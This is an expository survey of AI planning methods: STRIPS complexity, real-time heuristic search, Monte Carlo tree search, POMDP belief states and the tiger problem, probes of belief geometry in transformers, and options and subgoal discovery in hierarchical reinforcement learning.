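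The program reasons backwards from the goal to find useful operators and forwards from the start to apply them. Bush and colleagues compare what they found in a Sokoban network to bidirectional search, which also works from both ends until the two searches meet.

In STRIPS, a fact stays true unless an operator deletes it. An earlier planner by Green relied on theorem proving alone and could not solve nontrivial problems, largely because of the frame problem. This is the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. The STRIPS convention avoids the problem, but whoever writes the operators must account for every side effect. For example, the goto operator must delete any fact about the direction the robot was facing, even though the direction plays no part in the move.

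### How hard symbolic planning is

Thirty facts that can each be true or false can describe more than a billion states, which is the curse of dimensionality again. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that even deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these, and computer scientists generally believe that they are harder than NP-complete ones.

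A planner can save memory by repeatedly halving the problem. To decide whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, it tries every possible halfway state and checks each half the same way. With 30 facts, the shortest plan never has more than about a billion steps, so after 30 halvings the planner is checking single steps. It stores only about 30 states at a time, but it may run for an extremely long time. Bylander proved that STRIPS planning is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE by translating the steps of a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, into operators. A fast planner for every STRIPS problem could therefore be used to solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

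Planning stays PSPACE-complete even if each operator has only two preconditions and two effects. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) studies operators with one precondition and one effect, for which planning is NP-hard but not known to be NP-complete. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time, with a computer-checked proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed the proof that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Lower bounds on running time that assumed the hypothesis lost their support, but NP-hardness and PSPACE-completeness results such as Bylander's still hold because they rely only on translations between problems.

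Some familiar planning problems are much easier than the worst case. In Blocksworld, a planner can quickly find a plan by putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up, though the plan may be longer than necessary. Bylander found only one tractable class that means-ends analysis seemed able to solve easily, the one in which operators have no preconditions. Designers can also supply methods for breaking large tasks into smaller ones, as in hierarchical task networks.

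### Acting before the search is finished

A* finds the whole path before the agent takes its first step, which is impractical for large problems. Korf (1988), in *Real-Time Heuristic Search*, and in a longer article in 1990, borrowed a solution from chess programs, which look a limited distance ahead and then commit to a move. His algorithm, real-time A* or RTA*, works as follows:

1. Look ahead from the current state to a fixed depth.
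2. Compute g + h for each state at that depth, counting g from the current state, and give each possible first move the lowest score reachable through it.
3. Make the best first move, and only that one, because looking ahead again from the new state may change the choice of second move.
4. Store the score of the second-best move as the new estimate for the state the agent has just left.
5. Repeat, using stored estimates where they exist.

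Apart from the fourth step, this is close to model predictive control. The memory prevents endless loops, because each lap raises the lowest estimate on the loop until leaving it has a lower estimated cost. Korf proved that RTA* always reaches the goal if there are finitely many states, every move has a positive cost and the goal can be reached from every state. If some moves can't be undone, the agent may walk into a dead end.

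A variant, learning RTA* (LRTA*), stores the best score instead of the second-best. With one-step look-ahead, this is the Bellman update from dynamic programming, applied only to the states the agent visits. Suppose each move in the corridor costs 1, h starts at 0 everywhere, and the agent in cell 3 looks one move ahead. Both directions look equally good. If the agent goes left, it takes six moves to reach cell 5, walking to cell 1 and back first (ignoring bumps against the wall). On its next run from cell 3, it follows the stored estimates straight to cell 5 in two moves. Over many runs from randomly chosen starts, with ties broken at random, the estimates along optimal paths converge to the exact costs, provided they begin as underestimates.

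Korf tested RTA* on sliding-tile puzzles, which have numbered tiles in a square frame with one empty space. His heuristic estimated the number of moves remaining by adding up how many squares each tile was from its proper place. This sum is never an overestimate, because each move shifts one tile by one square. On the 15-tile puzzle, RTA* looked 22 moves ahead and found solutions averaging 106 moves, twice the optimum of 53. Looking 25 moves ahead, it solved the 24-tile puzzle in about 400 moves, while Korf estimated that the best solutions took about 100. No one had previously reported solving the 24-tile puzzle by heuristic search.

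### Monte Carlo tree search

Fixed-depth search needs a reasonable estimate at the point where it stops, and programmers had trouble writing one for the board game Go. Coulom (2006), in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, used the results of random games instead. His program, Crazy Stone, starts with only the current position in memory and builds a tree of possible continuations, one simulated game at a time. In its general form, the method repeats four steps:

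1. Selection: follow moves down the stored tree, favouring those that have done well so far but still trying the others.
2. Expansion: on leaving the stored tree, add a new position to it.
3. Simulation: play on with random moves until the game ends.
4. Backup: use the result to update the visit counts and estimated values of the positions along the path.

When time runs out, the program plays the move that looks best at the root of the tree. AlphaZero later replaced the random games with a neural network's estimates.

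Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, gave a precise rule for the selection step. They treated each position as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In their algorithm, UCT, the program picks the action a in state s with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c√(ln N(s) / N(s, a)),

where Q is the average result so far, N(s) counts visits to the state, N(s, a) counts how often the program tried the action there, and c sets how much it explores. Suppose that after 100 visits one move has averaged 0.6 over 90 tries and another 0.4 over 10. With c = √2, the scores are about 0.92 and 1.36, so the program tries the weaker-looking move again. If the tries had been split 70 to 30, it would have narrowly preferred the stronger one, by 0.96 to 0.95.

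Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, for MDPs with a fixed number of steps, the chance of choosing a wrong action at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. Their planner needs only a simulator, not a table of transition probabilities. In artificial games with B moves per turn and D turns, the number of simulations needed to find the right move grew roughly as B^(D/2), while the number of possible games grows as B^D.

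It is less clear that UCT uses its simulations well. A gambler loses money on every bad pull, but a simulated bad move uses up only computing time. Coulom pointed out that exploring bad moves does no harm as long as the program ends up choosing a good one. In *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman later argued that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for an agent that has to decide as it goes along.

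Combining the simulation results is also difficult. Coulom compared estimates of a position's value after some number of simulations with its value after twice as many. After 128 simulations, the mean of all the results was about 3 points too low on average, because it includes bad moves. The value of the best-looking move was 37 points too high, because with so few simulations that move is often just the luckiest. He therefore used a mixture that relied more on the strongest moves as the number of simulations grew.

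Crazy Stone also plays better with more thinking time, which is Garfinkel's sign of planning. Against the program GNU Go on a small board, it won 25% of its games with 4 minutes per game, 32% with 8 and 36% with 16. There were only 100 games at each setting, so the improvement could be partly luck. Most of its losses came from tactics that ran deeper than it could search.

### Policies that solve a whole family of problems

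All these planners start again with each new problem, whereas a general policy is meant to solve every problem in a family, such as Blocksworld with any number of blocks. Actions such as "move block 7" don't exist in smaller puzzles, so the Blocksworld policies of Ståhlberg and colleagues score possible next states rather than actions, and the agent goes to the state with the highest score. The scores come from a graph neural network, which keeps a list of numbers for each object and updates it in 30 rounds, using the facts that mention the object. The same weights work for any number of objects.

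They trained one policy per family on small problems and tested it on larger ones. The Blocksworld training puzzles had at most 7 blocks and the test puzzles up to 20. These are the results for the version of training that considered every possible next state:

| Task | Test problems solved | Plan length compared with the shortest |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, several towers | 26 of 26 | 1.00 |
| Carrying balls between rooms | 20 of 20 | 1.00 |
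| Collecting rewards in a grid | 12 of 15 | 1.21 |
| Finding keys and opening doors | 11 of 14 | 1.50 |
| Delivering packages by truck and plane | 8 of 22 | 63.8 |

The length comparison covers only problems for which a conventional planner found a shortest plan in time. The near-optimal Blocksworld plans surprised the researchers because finding shortest plans in that domain is hard in general.

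This kind of network struggles with packages partly because it can't relate three objects at once, which it must do to tell whether a package's vehicle is already in the destination city. When Ståhlberg and colleagues added a fact indicating whether each package was in the right city, the policy solved 91% of the problems. When they also replaced the training objective, which required the shortest plans, with one that required reaching the goal without going in circles, it solved all of them, with plans only 11% longer than the shortest. Finding the shortest plans is as intractable here as in Blocksworld.

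With 30 rounds of updates, the network can't compute paths longer than 30 steps in the grid. An agent may therefore fail to head for a reward farther away, whereas a planner could search longer.

These policies don't search, but they still need a model to determine which states can come next. In the tests reported in the table, the agent also recorded visited states to avoid returning to them. Someone had to write the facts and operators in advance.

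### Where the graph comes from

Search theory specifies its procedures precisely enough to program them and often to prove that they work, but it takes the description of the problem as given. Hart and colleagues wrote that their discussion did not cover how to define successors and costs so that the graph realistically represents a particular problem. Their proof gives a condition that a heuristic must satisfy but no method for finding one. In the examples here, people usually supplied both the description and the heuristic, by choosing straight-line distance for roads or by adding the one fact that the package network couldn't work out. A network that learns to play from images of a board receives neither a list of facts nor a heuristic, so if it searches, it must have learned some version of both.

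## Planning with hidden state, from the 1960s

So far, the agents have known which state they were in. A robot in an office building often doesn't, because many corridors look alike and its wheels sometimes slip. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, gave the general framework for such problems, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP whose state the agent can't see. The agent receives an observation instead, and O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′.

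### Beliefs as states

A robot that reacted only to its latest observation would do the same thing in every corridor that looked the same. It needs a memory, but a full record of its past would grow with every step. The solution is to keep a belief state b, which assigns a probability b(s) to every state s. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a),

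where the sum runs over all states s. The sum predicts where the action has taken the agent, O gives more weight to states that fit the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four cells in which cell 3 is the goal and the other three look identical. Moves succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise go the opposite way. An agent starts with a probability of 1/3 on each of cells 1, 2 and 4. If it moves right and doesn't see the goal, it should update those probabilities to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it moves right again and still doesn't see the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the agent is probably in cell 4, pushing against the end wall.

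The agent's belief b captures everything in its history that helps estimate the current state, so beliefs have the Markov property. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs. The actions stay the same, the expected reward for action a is Σ b(s)R(s, a), and the next belief depends on which observation arrives. The Bellman equation applies as before. Although the expected reward depends on the agent's beliefs, the agent can't gain by being overoptimistic, because a correct model keeps its beliefs equal to the true probabilities.

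### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent facing two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives a reward of 10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, so opening one has an expected reward of (10 − 100)/2 = −45.

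Suppose the agent hears a growl on the left. Its belief that the tiger is there rises to 0.85, and opening the right door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. An agent that acted on the most likely state would open that door and lose on average. After a second growl on the left, the belief is 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and the expected reward of opening the right door rises to about 6.7. If the second growl had come from the right, the belief would have returned to 0.5.

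How long should the agent listen? If the game ends when it opens a door and there is no discounting, the expected totals, including the cost of listening, are:

| When the agent opens a door | Expected total |
|---|---|
| At once | −45 |
| After one growl | −7.5 |
| When one side leads by two growls | 4.0 |
| When one side leads by three | 5.2 |
| When one side leads by four | 4.2 |

The best rule is to wait for a lead of three. In the original version, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening, the game continues, and later rewards are discounted. More listening then delays later rounds, so the best lead is two. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the best lead rises to five.

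The agent listens because listening leads to beliefs from which it can get more reward, not because it was given curiosity or a bonus for exploring. The theory doesn't distinguish between actions that gather information and actions that change the world, since most actions do some of both. For example, a robot that moves forward and hits a wall also learns that it was in a dead end.

### Why the value function is made of straight lines

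There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so value iteration can't go through them one by one. Over a finite number of steps it doesn't have to. A plan for t steps is a tree that specifies a first action and then, for each possible observation, a plan for the remaining t − 1 steps. If the true state is s, tree p has some expected return αₚ(s). From belief b it is worth the average Σ b(s)αₚ(s), which is a linear function of b. The agent picks the best tree, so

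V(b) = max over p of Σ b(s)αₚ(s).

The maximum of several linear functions is piecewise linear and convex, meaning its graph consists of flat pieces and never bends downwards. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* shows this property and uses it to compute optimal policies.

In the tiger problem with one step left, let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the left door is worth 10 − 110b, opening the right door is worth 110b − 100, and listening is worth −1. Opening the left door is best when b is below 0.1, listening is best between 0.1 and 0.9, and opening the right door is best above 0.9. Each action's value is a linear function of b, defined by two numbers, so three pairs of numbers give the value of every belief. With two steps left there are 27 policy trees, but only five of them are best for any belief.

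Convexity also explains why information is valuable. The beliefs an agent might hold after listening average out to its present belief. Because the graph never bends downwards, the average value of those later beliefs is at least the value of the present one. Suppose an agent has a belief of 0.85 and one decision left, and its best option is worth −1. If it could first hear another growl, it would have a 74.5% chance of reaching 0.97, where opening a door is worth 6.7, and a 25.5% chance of returning to 0.5, where the best option is still worth −1. The average is 4.7, so hearing the growl adds 5.7 to the expected reward, while listening subtracts only 1.

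### Limits of exact planning

The number of trees grows extremely fast, from 2,187 with three steps to more than 14 million with four in the tiger problem. Kaelbling and colleagues developed an algorithm that avoids listing most of the useless trees, but even this became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. Using approximations, they found a very good solution to a navigation problem with 89 states.

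Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete when the state is hidden, whereas dynamic programming solves ordinary MDPs in polynomial time. Over an infinite horizon, no algorithm can determine for every POMDP whether any policy yields more than a given amount of reward (the problem is undecidable). If rewards are discounted, a planner can still approximate the best value to any desired accuracy by using a long enough finite horizon, because very distant rewards add little to the total.

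Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that an agent most likely can't always carry out an optimal policy efficiently, even after unlimited computation in advance. This limits amortized planning, because some POMDPs probably have no optimal policy that a network of reasonable size could run quickly, however long it is trained. The tiger problem is an easy case, because the agent can act optimally by counting how many more growls it has heard on one side than on the other, without computing a probability.

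The theory also assumes that the agent's model is complete and correct. Bayes' rule can never raise the probability of a state that the model leaves out. Suppose there is a tiger behind each door and growls come equally often from each side. An agent that considers only the two original possibilities will eventually, by chance, hear two more growls from one side than from the other. This takes four growls on average. The agent will then be 97% sure that the door with fewer growls is safe, and will open it.

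The model penalizes the agent for listening but not for updating its belief. This is reasonable for two doors, but with 30 true-or-false facts, a full belief contains more than a billion probabilities, and each observation can change all of them. Theories that penalize the agent for computation came later.

### Belief states in sequence models

Most researchers who look for anything like a belief in trained networks use hidden Markov models, which are POMDPs without actions or rewards. In these models, a hidden state changes at random and emits a symbol at each step. An observer needs a belief about the hidden state to predict the next symbol as well as possible.

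In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences generated by a process with three hidden states. A belief assigns a probability to each state, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can occur form a fractal. A linear probe on the network's activations reproduced this fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the probe's output collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

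In a second process, every third symbol shows whether the two random symbols before it differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next symbol. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched distances between next-symbol predictions (0.31). The network therefore kept information that would matter only later, though a probe could recover it only from all the layers together. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that attention, which combines information from different positions in the text, might build these beliefs by moving information within the space of beliefs.

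Large language models can also encode beliefs about the hidden state of a process that first appears in their prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The best probe for each combination of language model and process reached an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When they changed the activations to encode a different belief, the predictions shifted towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not produce this shift.

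The high R² values are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, because in three of the four families of processes, probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences in which each symbol depended at most on the one before. A belief also determines the probabilities of the next symbol, so changing the belief may have worked only by changing those probabilities. Balcells and colleagues were able to change the belief without changing the next-symbol probabilities, and the change persisted in later layers, but it is unresolved whether this affects predictions further ahead. Models may also track beliefs only when the task requires it. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that a model used different representations when the latest observation nearly identified the hidden state.

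The evidence from ordinary-looking text is weaker. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write documents while steering its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. At each token (a word or part of one), there was a 5% chance of switching to a neighbouring direction. A second model was trained from scratch on these documents. A probe of this model recovered the belief about the current direction with an R² of 0.49 and identified the direction 58% of the time, against 76% for an ideal observer with full access to the first model. A control model reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents, although it had trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring. Most of the score therefore required only recognizing the direction from the text. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 to the second model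 having learned how the directions follow one another.

### Agents that act on what they remember

Networks trained by reward seem to keep only part of the belief. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) studied agents in several POMDPs, using recurrent networks that carry a memory from one step to the next. During training, the memory came to hold more information about the belief over variables that mattered for good decisions, and less about the belief over other variables.

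In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in a richer setting called ForageWorld. The agent moves around a 96-by-96 grid but sees only a 9-by-11 window around itself. It has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. Food patches run out temporarily, so it must leave them and come back later. Every episode has a new layout. The researchers trained a recurrent network with 512 memory units by model-free reinforcement learning for 3 billion steps. In the main version, the network also had to output the agent's position relative to its starting point.

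Trained agents explored in widening loops and then returned to food patches by direct routes. In 7,978 decisions about which patch to revisit, they preferred patches they had visited recently or where they had seen more cows, and tended to avoid those where they had met predators. A linear decoder used the network's memory to predict roughly where the agent would be 50 to 100 steps later, and did so better than a baseline that used the agent's average movement. Simmons-Edler and colleagues take this as evidence of long-range planning without a world model.

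However, decoding fell to chance when agents were trained without the extra objective of reporting their position. Those agents did worse in large arenas but moved in much the same way, so the loops and direct returns evidently don't require a position code that a linear decoder can read. A decoder might also be picking up regular habits, such as circling back to the starting point. The decoder recovers a single position, whereas a belief would also represent the agent's uncertainty about it.

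Finding a perfect belief about the hidden state in an agent would not show that the agent plans. Kaelbling and colleagues divide their agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which turns the belief into an action. The experiments with hidden Markov models can detect only the state estimator, because the sequence predictors they test have no actions to choose between. Planning over beliefs means predicting how an action would change the belief before taking that action.

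Two agents in the single-round tiger game could hold identical beliefs but choose their actions in different ways. One looks ahead to what it might hear, while the other counts growls and opens a door once one side leads by three. If the penalty for listening rises from 1 to 2, it becomes best to open at a lead of two, which gives an expected total of 1.3, compared with 0.9 for a lead of three. Only the first agent will adjust when it learns the new penalty, as in the corridor when the reward moved.

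## Subgoals and longer actions, from the 1970s

Suppose a planner chooses among three actions at each of ten steps, and every good route goes through a certain doorway on the fifth step. If the planner is given the doorway as a subgoal, it can plan the routes to and from the doorway separately. Each half has only 243 possible action sequences, compared with 59,049 for the whole route. This reduction depends on having the subgoal, which programmers supplied by hand in the 1970s.

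### Hierarchies written by hand

Earl Sacerdoti's program ABSTRIPS, which he described in 1974, extended STRIPS to rank preconditions by importance. Suppose a robot has to push a box into the next room. Whether there is a door between the rooms ranks highest because the robot can't create one. Whether the door is open ranks lower, and whether the robot is standing next to the box ranks lower still. ABSTRIPS first makes an outline that satisfies only the highest-ranked preconditions, then adds steps to satisfy the next rank, and so on. If it can't fill in the details, it looks for another outline. The programmer supplied a rough ranking, and the program adjusted it by checking which facts the robot could easily change.

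Hierarchical task networks, which also date from the 1970s, contain more human knowledge. The planner receives a task, such as delivering a package to another city, and a set of methods for breaking tasks into smaller ones. One method might be to drive to the airport, fly, and drive to the address. The planner keeps applying methods until only executable actions remain. It can't find a plan that the methods don't produce, even if that plan would work.

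Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved in 1994 that planning with unrestricted task networks is undecidable, as is planning with hidden state over an infinite horizon. A STRIPS planner has only finitely many states to consider, but a task-network planner must also keep track of unfinished tasks. That list can grow without limit because a method may include the same task that it breaks down. The problem becomes decidable if every method puts its subtasks in a strict order. Good methods can make a particular problem far easier, but planning with methods is harder in general than planning without them.

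### Options

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh brought longer actions into Markov decision processes in 1999. They called these actions options. Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, give the standard definition, in which an option has three parts:

- I, the set of states where the option may start.
- π, the policy that the agent follows while the option lasts.
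- β(s), the probability that the option stops in state s.

In the corridor, the option "run right" can start in cells 1 to 4, its policy is to go right, and it stops in cell 5. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step.

Options take different amounts of time, so an agent that chooses among them faces a semi-Markov decision process, in which the time between decisions can vary. The Bellman equation changes very little:

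V*(s) = max over o of [R(s, o) + Σ P(s′ | s, o) V*(s′)].

R(s, o) is the expected discounted reward that the agent collects while option o lasts. P(s′ | s, o) includes the discount for the time the option takes, so it is no longer a plain probability. With a discount of 0.9 per move, if an option reaches a doorway after two moves half the time and after four moves otherwise, P for the doorway is (0.9² + 0.9⁴)/2, or about 0.73. Adding options doesn't change the optimal values as long as the ordinary actions remain available.

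Value iteration took four sweeps to solve the corridor. With "run right" it takes one, because the option reaches the reward from every cell, so the first sweep gives each cell its correct value. This speedup depends on starting with low guesses. If the initial guess is 1 everywhere, value iteration needs three sweeps with or without the option, because it uses the highest estimate in each cell, and the estimates for single moves stay above the option's true value until later sweeps lower them.

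The single sweep is also a little misleading, because R already contains the four numbers that the sweeps were supposed to find, and those had to be computed first. Jinnai and colleagues say that they assume the agent has a model of each option and don't count the computation needed to produce it. That computation is worthwhile if the agent can use the option again for other tasks. In their survey *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) warn that finding a hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the original problem without one. They also point out that an agent with an imperfect world model accumulates less error when it predicts the result of a whole option, because it applies the model fewer times.

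An agent that always finishes an option before choosing again may do worse than one that reconsiders at every step. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot whose ready-made skill for opening doors fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. Letting the robot interrupt its options would help, but the simple semi-Markov description would no longer fit, and the robot would have to make decisions more often.

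### Merging states

Besides using options to make fewer decisions, an agent can merge states so that it has fewer to plan over, which is called state abstraction. It can merge two states without making its plans worse if, for every action, they have the same expected reward and the same probability of leading to each group of merged states. Suppose the corridor is two lanes wide and the lanes are identical except for the colour of the floor. The agent can merge each pair of side-by-side cells and plan with half as many states.

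Exact matches are rare, so it is important to know how much an approximate match costs. Suppose we merge states only if their optimal action values differ by at most ε for every action. The merged problem averages the rewards and transitions within each group. Let D be the largest error in its action values. Averaging adds an error of at most ε, and errors in the values of later states add at most γD, so D ≤ ε + γD, which gives D ≤ ε/(1 − γ). A greedy policy with errors of that size loses at most 2D/(1 − γ), so merging costs at most

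2ε/(1 − γ)².

The bound is 200 times ε when γ is 0.9. If the reward at the end of the second lane is 0.98 instead of 1, ε is 0.02 and the bound is 4, although no state is worth more than 1. The true loss is zero, because going right is still best in both lanes. The bound covers the worst case, in which small errors repeatedly push the agent towards the wrong action.

Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, sets three requirements for both merging states and adding options. The agent must still be able to represent near-optimal behaviour, it must be able to build the abstraction efficiently, and the abstraction must reduce the time the agent needs to plan or learn. States merged this way stay merged for every decision, but a planner can also simplify a task for a single occasion.

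### Where good subgoals come from

Researchers have proposed many ways for an agent to find its own options. They disagree about what to look for, and even the corridor has a different best option under each of four common criteria:

| Criterion | Choice in the corridor |
|---|---|
| Bottlenecks: reach the state that lies on the most shortest paths | Go to cell 3 |
| Coverage: help a random walk visit every state sooner | Connect cells 1 and 5 |
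| Planning time: reduce the number of sweeps, with one fixed start and one fixed end | Run from cell 2 to cell 5 |
| Reward: earn the most with the fewest decisions | Run to cell 5 from anywhere |

Bottlenecks are the most intuitive choice. A doorway between two rooms is useful for many tasks because an agent has to pass through it to reach any goal in the other room. One method measures how often a state lies on the shortest path between two others. In the corridor, cell 3 lies between four of the six pairs of other cells, while cells 2 and 4 lie between three. Another method looks for states that are common in successful attempts and rare in failed ones. The agent has to succeed several times before this method gives it any options, so the method can't help with the first success.

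Coverage is meant to help an agent that hasn't found the reward yet. An agent that moves at random needs 20 moves on average to visit all five cells from the worst starting cell. If we add an option that runs from either end to the other, the corridor becomes a ring and the agent needs only 10 decisions, although each run still takes four moves. Klissarov and colleagues generalize this method by connecting the two states that are farthest apart, as measured by how slowly a random walk spreads between them.

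The agent is supposed to maximize reward, but return alone can't show which options are worth having, because the agent can already earn the highest possible return with ordinary actions. *Natural Option Critic* (2018) points out that most methods look for options with a property that merely seems useful, whereas the option-critic adjusts its options directly to increase the expected return. Wan and Sutton (2022), in *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning*, consider an objective that combines reward with a penalty for each decision. With only one task, the best option under this objective is the whole solution, as in the last row of the table, and it is usually useless for other tasks.

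Wan and Sutton therefore use several tasks and fewer options than tasks, so that each option has to be part of several solutions. Their objective adds up the return from every task and subtracts a penalty for each option the agent has to consider at each decision. In one example, the agent starts in the left of two connected rooms and has four possible goals in the right one. The best option stops one cell past the doorway, which is the bottleneck, because the paths to all four goals share the first step out of the doorway and stopping there would add a decision to each task. In a world with four rooms, their algorithm found options that led to the entrances of rooms and made planning about as fast as two hand-designed options did.

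Others judge options by how well they summarize behaviour. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats option discovery as a form of compression: one option should explain as much as possible of what an agent has learned to do across several tasks. Klissarov and colleagues report Solway and colleagues' result that the hierarchy which best accounts for the solutions to a family of tasks also minimizes the geometric mean of the number of attempts an agent needs to learn a task in that family.

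These criteria often lead to similar options in worlds of rooms and doors, which may be why so many experiments use such worlds. Options that suit one task can make another harder to learn. Some of the disagreement probably reflects different purposes, since an agent looking for an unknown reward needs different options from one with a complete map.

### Choosing the best options is hard

Planning time is the easiest criterion to state exactly. Jinnai and colleagues look for the smallest set of options that lets value iteration finish within a given number of sweeps. They mainly study point options, which start in one particular state and end in another. Without a restriction like this, the answer would always be a single option that solves the whole problem.

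A single point option from cell 2 to cell 5 reduces the number of sweeps the corridor needs from four to two. The first sweep gives correct values for cells 2 and 4, and the second for cells 1 and 3. Adding a second option doesn't help, because finishing in one sweep takes three options, one each from cells 1, 2 and 3. Adding options one at a time by picking the best at each step is therefore a poor strategy in general. In a six-state example by Jinnai and colleagues, the best single option is not even part of the best pair.

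Jinnai and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, even when actions have no random effects. Their proof uses set cover, a well-known NP-hard problem in which the aim is to cover all the elements of a set with as few of the available subsets as possible. Suppose the elements are the numbers 1 to 5 and the subsets are {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}. The proof turns this into a planning problem:

1. Each number and each subset becomes a state. A number leads to every subset that contains it.
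2. Each subset leads to an extra state, and the extra state leads to the goal. Every number is therefore three steps from the goal.
3. An option from a subset straight to the goal brings all the numbers in that subset within two steps.

Value iteration can finish in two sweeps with k options exactly when k subsets cover all the numbers. This example needs two options, one for each subset. A fast algorithm for choosing the fewest options would therefore also solve set cover quickly.

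Even an approximate answer is hard to find. If actions have no random effects, a fast algorithm can find a set at most about log n times larger than the smallest one, where n is the size of the problem. No fast algorithm can do substantially better unless P = NP. If actions do have random effects, then under a somewhat stronger assumption, no fast algorithm can do much better than returning every possible point option. Jinnai and colleagues' approximation algorithms also take longer than solving the original problem, so by Abel's second requirement they are no use to an agent, but researchers can use them to judge simpler methods. In a world with four rooms, the best options started close to the doorways, and a bottleneck method with only a few options did almost as well as the best possible choice.

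Real agents face families of related tasks, and useful families may be easier than the worst case, but nobody has proved this in general. Jinnai and colleagues showed that choosing options for a whole distribution of tasks is also NP-hard. Klissarov and colleagues describe a later method by Ivanov and colleagues that minimizes the average planning time over tasks with different starts and goals. That problem is NP-hard too, but it has efficient approximations with guarantees. Klissarov and colleagues list as an open question whether better guarantees are possible for problems with helpful structure, such as clear bottlenecks.

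### Subgoals inside a sequence model

A network might also learn subgoals without anyone choosing a criterion for them. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for subgoals in models they trained only to predict. The models learned from records of agents that had to visit coloured cells in a particular order while avoiding walls and other colours. In one version, the agent moved around a 7-by-7 grid with eight colours. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot had to control its eight joints to walk between four colours.

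The training data contained observations and actions but no rewards or goal labels. A transformer learned to predict the next action in the grid, and a recurrent network did the same for the robot. In most versions, the model also learned to predict the next observation. A linear probe could then read the agent's current subgoal from the transformer's activations, with accuracy rising from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% in the middle, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four subgoals. The probe became more confident as the agent got closer to its subgoal, as expected, since the first few steps towards red and green may be identical. The probe read a belief about another agent's hidden goal, much like the beliefs about hidden states in other sequence models.

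Kobayashi and colleagues then tested whether they could use these representations to steer the model. For each subgoal they trained a matrix U, called a controller, which changes the activations e in the middle of the network:

e ← e + Ue.

The original model's weights stayed fixed. With one controller switched on, the model acted as a policy for reaching that controller's subgoal. The researchers then switched the controllers on in the right order for tasks that were longer than any in the training data and combined the subgoals in new ways. In the grid, every training task had three pairs of colours, while the test task had six, and none of its five transitions between pairs had occurred in training. The model completed such tasks at a high rate. Controllers worked best in the middle layers, although the probe could decode the subgoal from the middle layers through the last.

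So far, the researchers had told the system which subgoal was active at each moment. They next trained a second network, the metacontroller, to work this out from unlabelled records. At each step t it proposes a code z̃, a list of eight numbers that determines a controller, and a switch β between 0 and 1 decides how much of the proposal to adopt:

z(t) = β(t) z̃(t) + (1 − β(t)) z(t − 1).

When β is 0, the old controller stays on, and when β is 1, a new one replaces it. The training objective didn't directly reward rare switching, but β still settled close to 0 or 1, and the switches almost perfectly matched the moments when the expert changed subgoals.

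The codes also worked in new situations, but less reliably. When the researchers inserted the code for a colour while the robot was already walking, the share of runs that reached that colour rose from 23% to 36%. For a pair of colours that had never followed each other in training, success rose from 10% to 24%. The researchers collected these codes from random runs, so some may have been poor examples.

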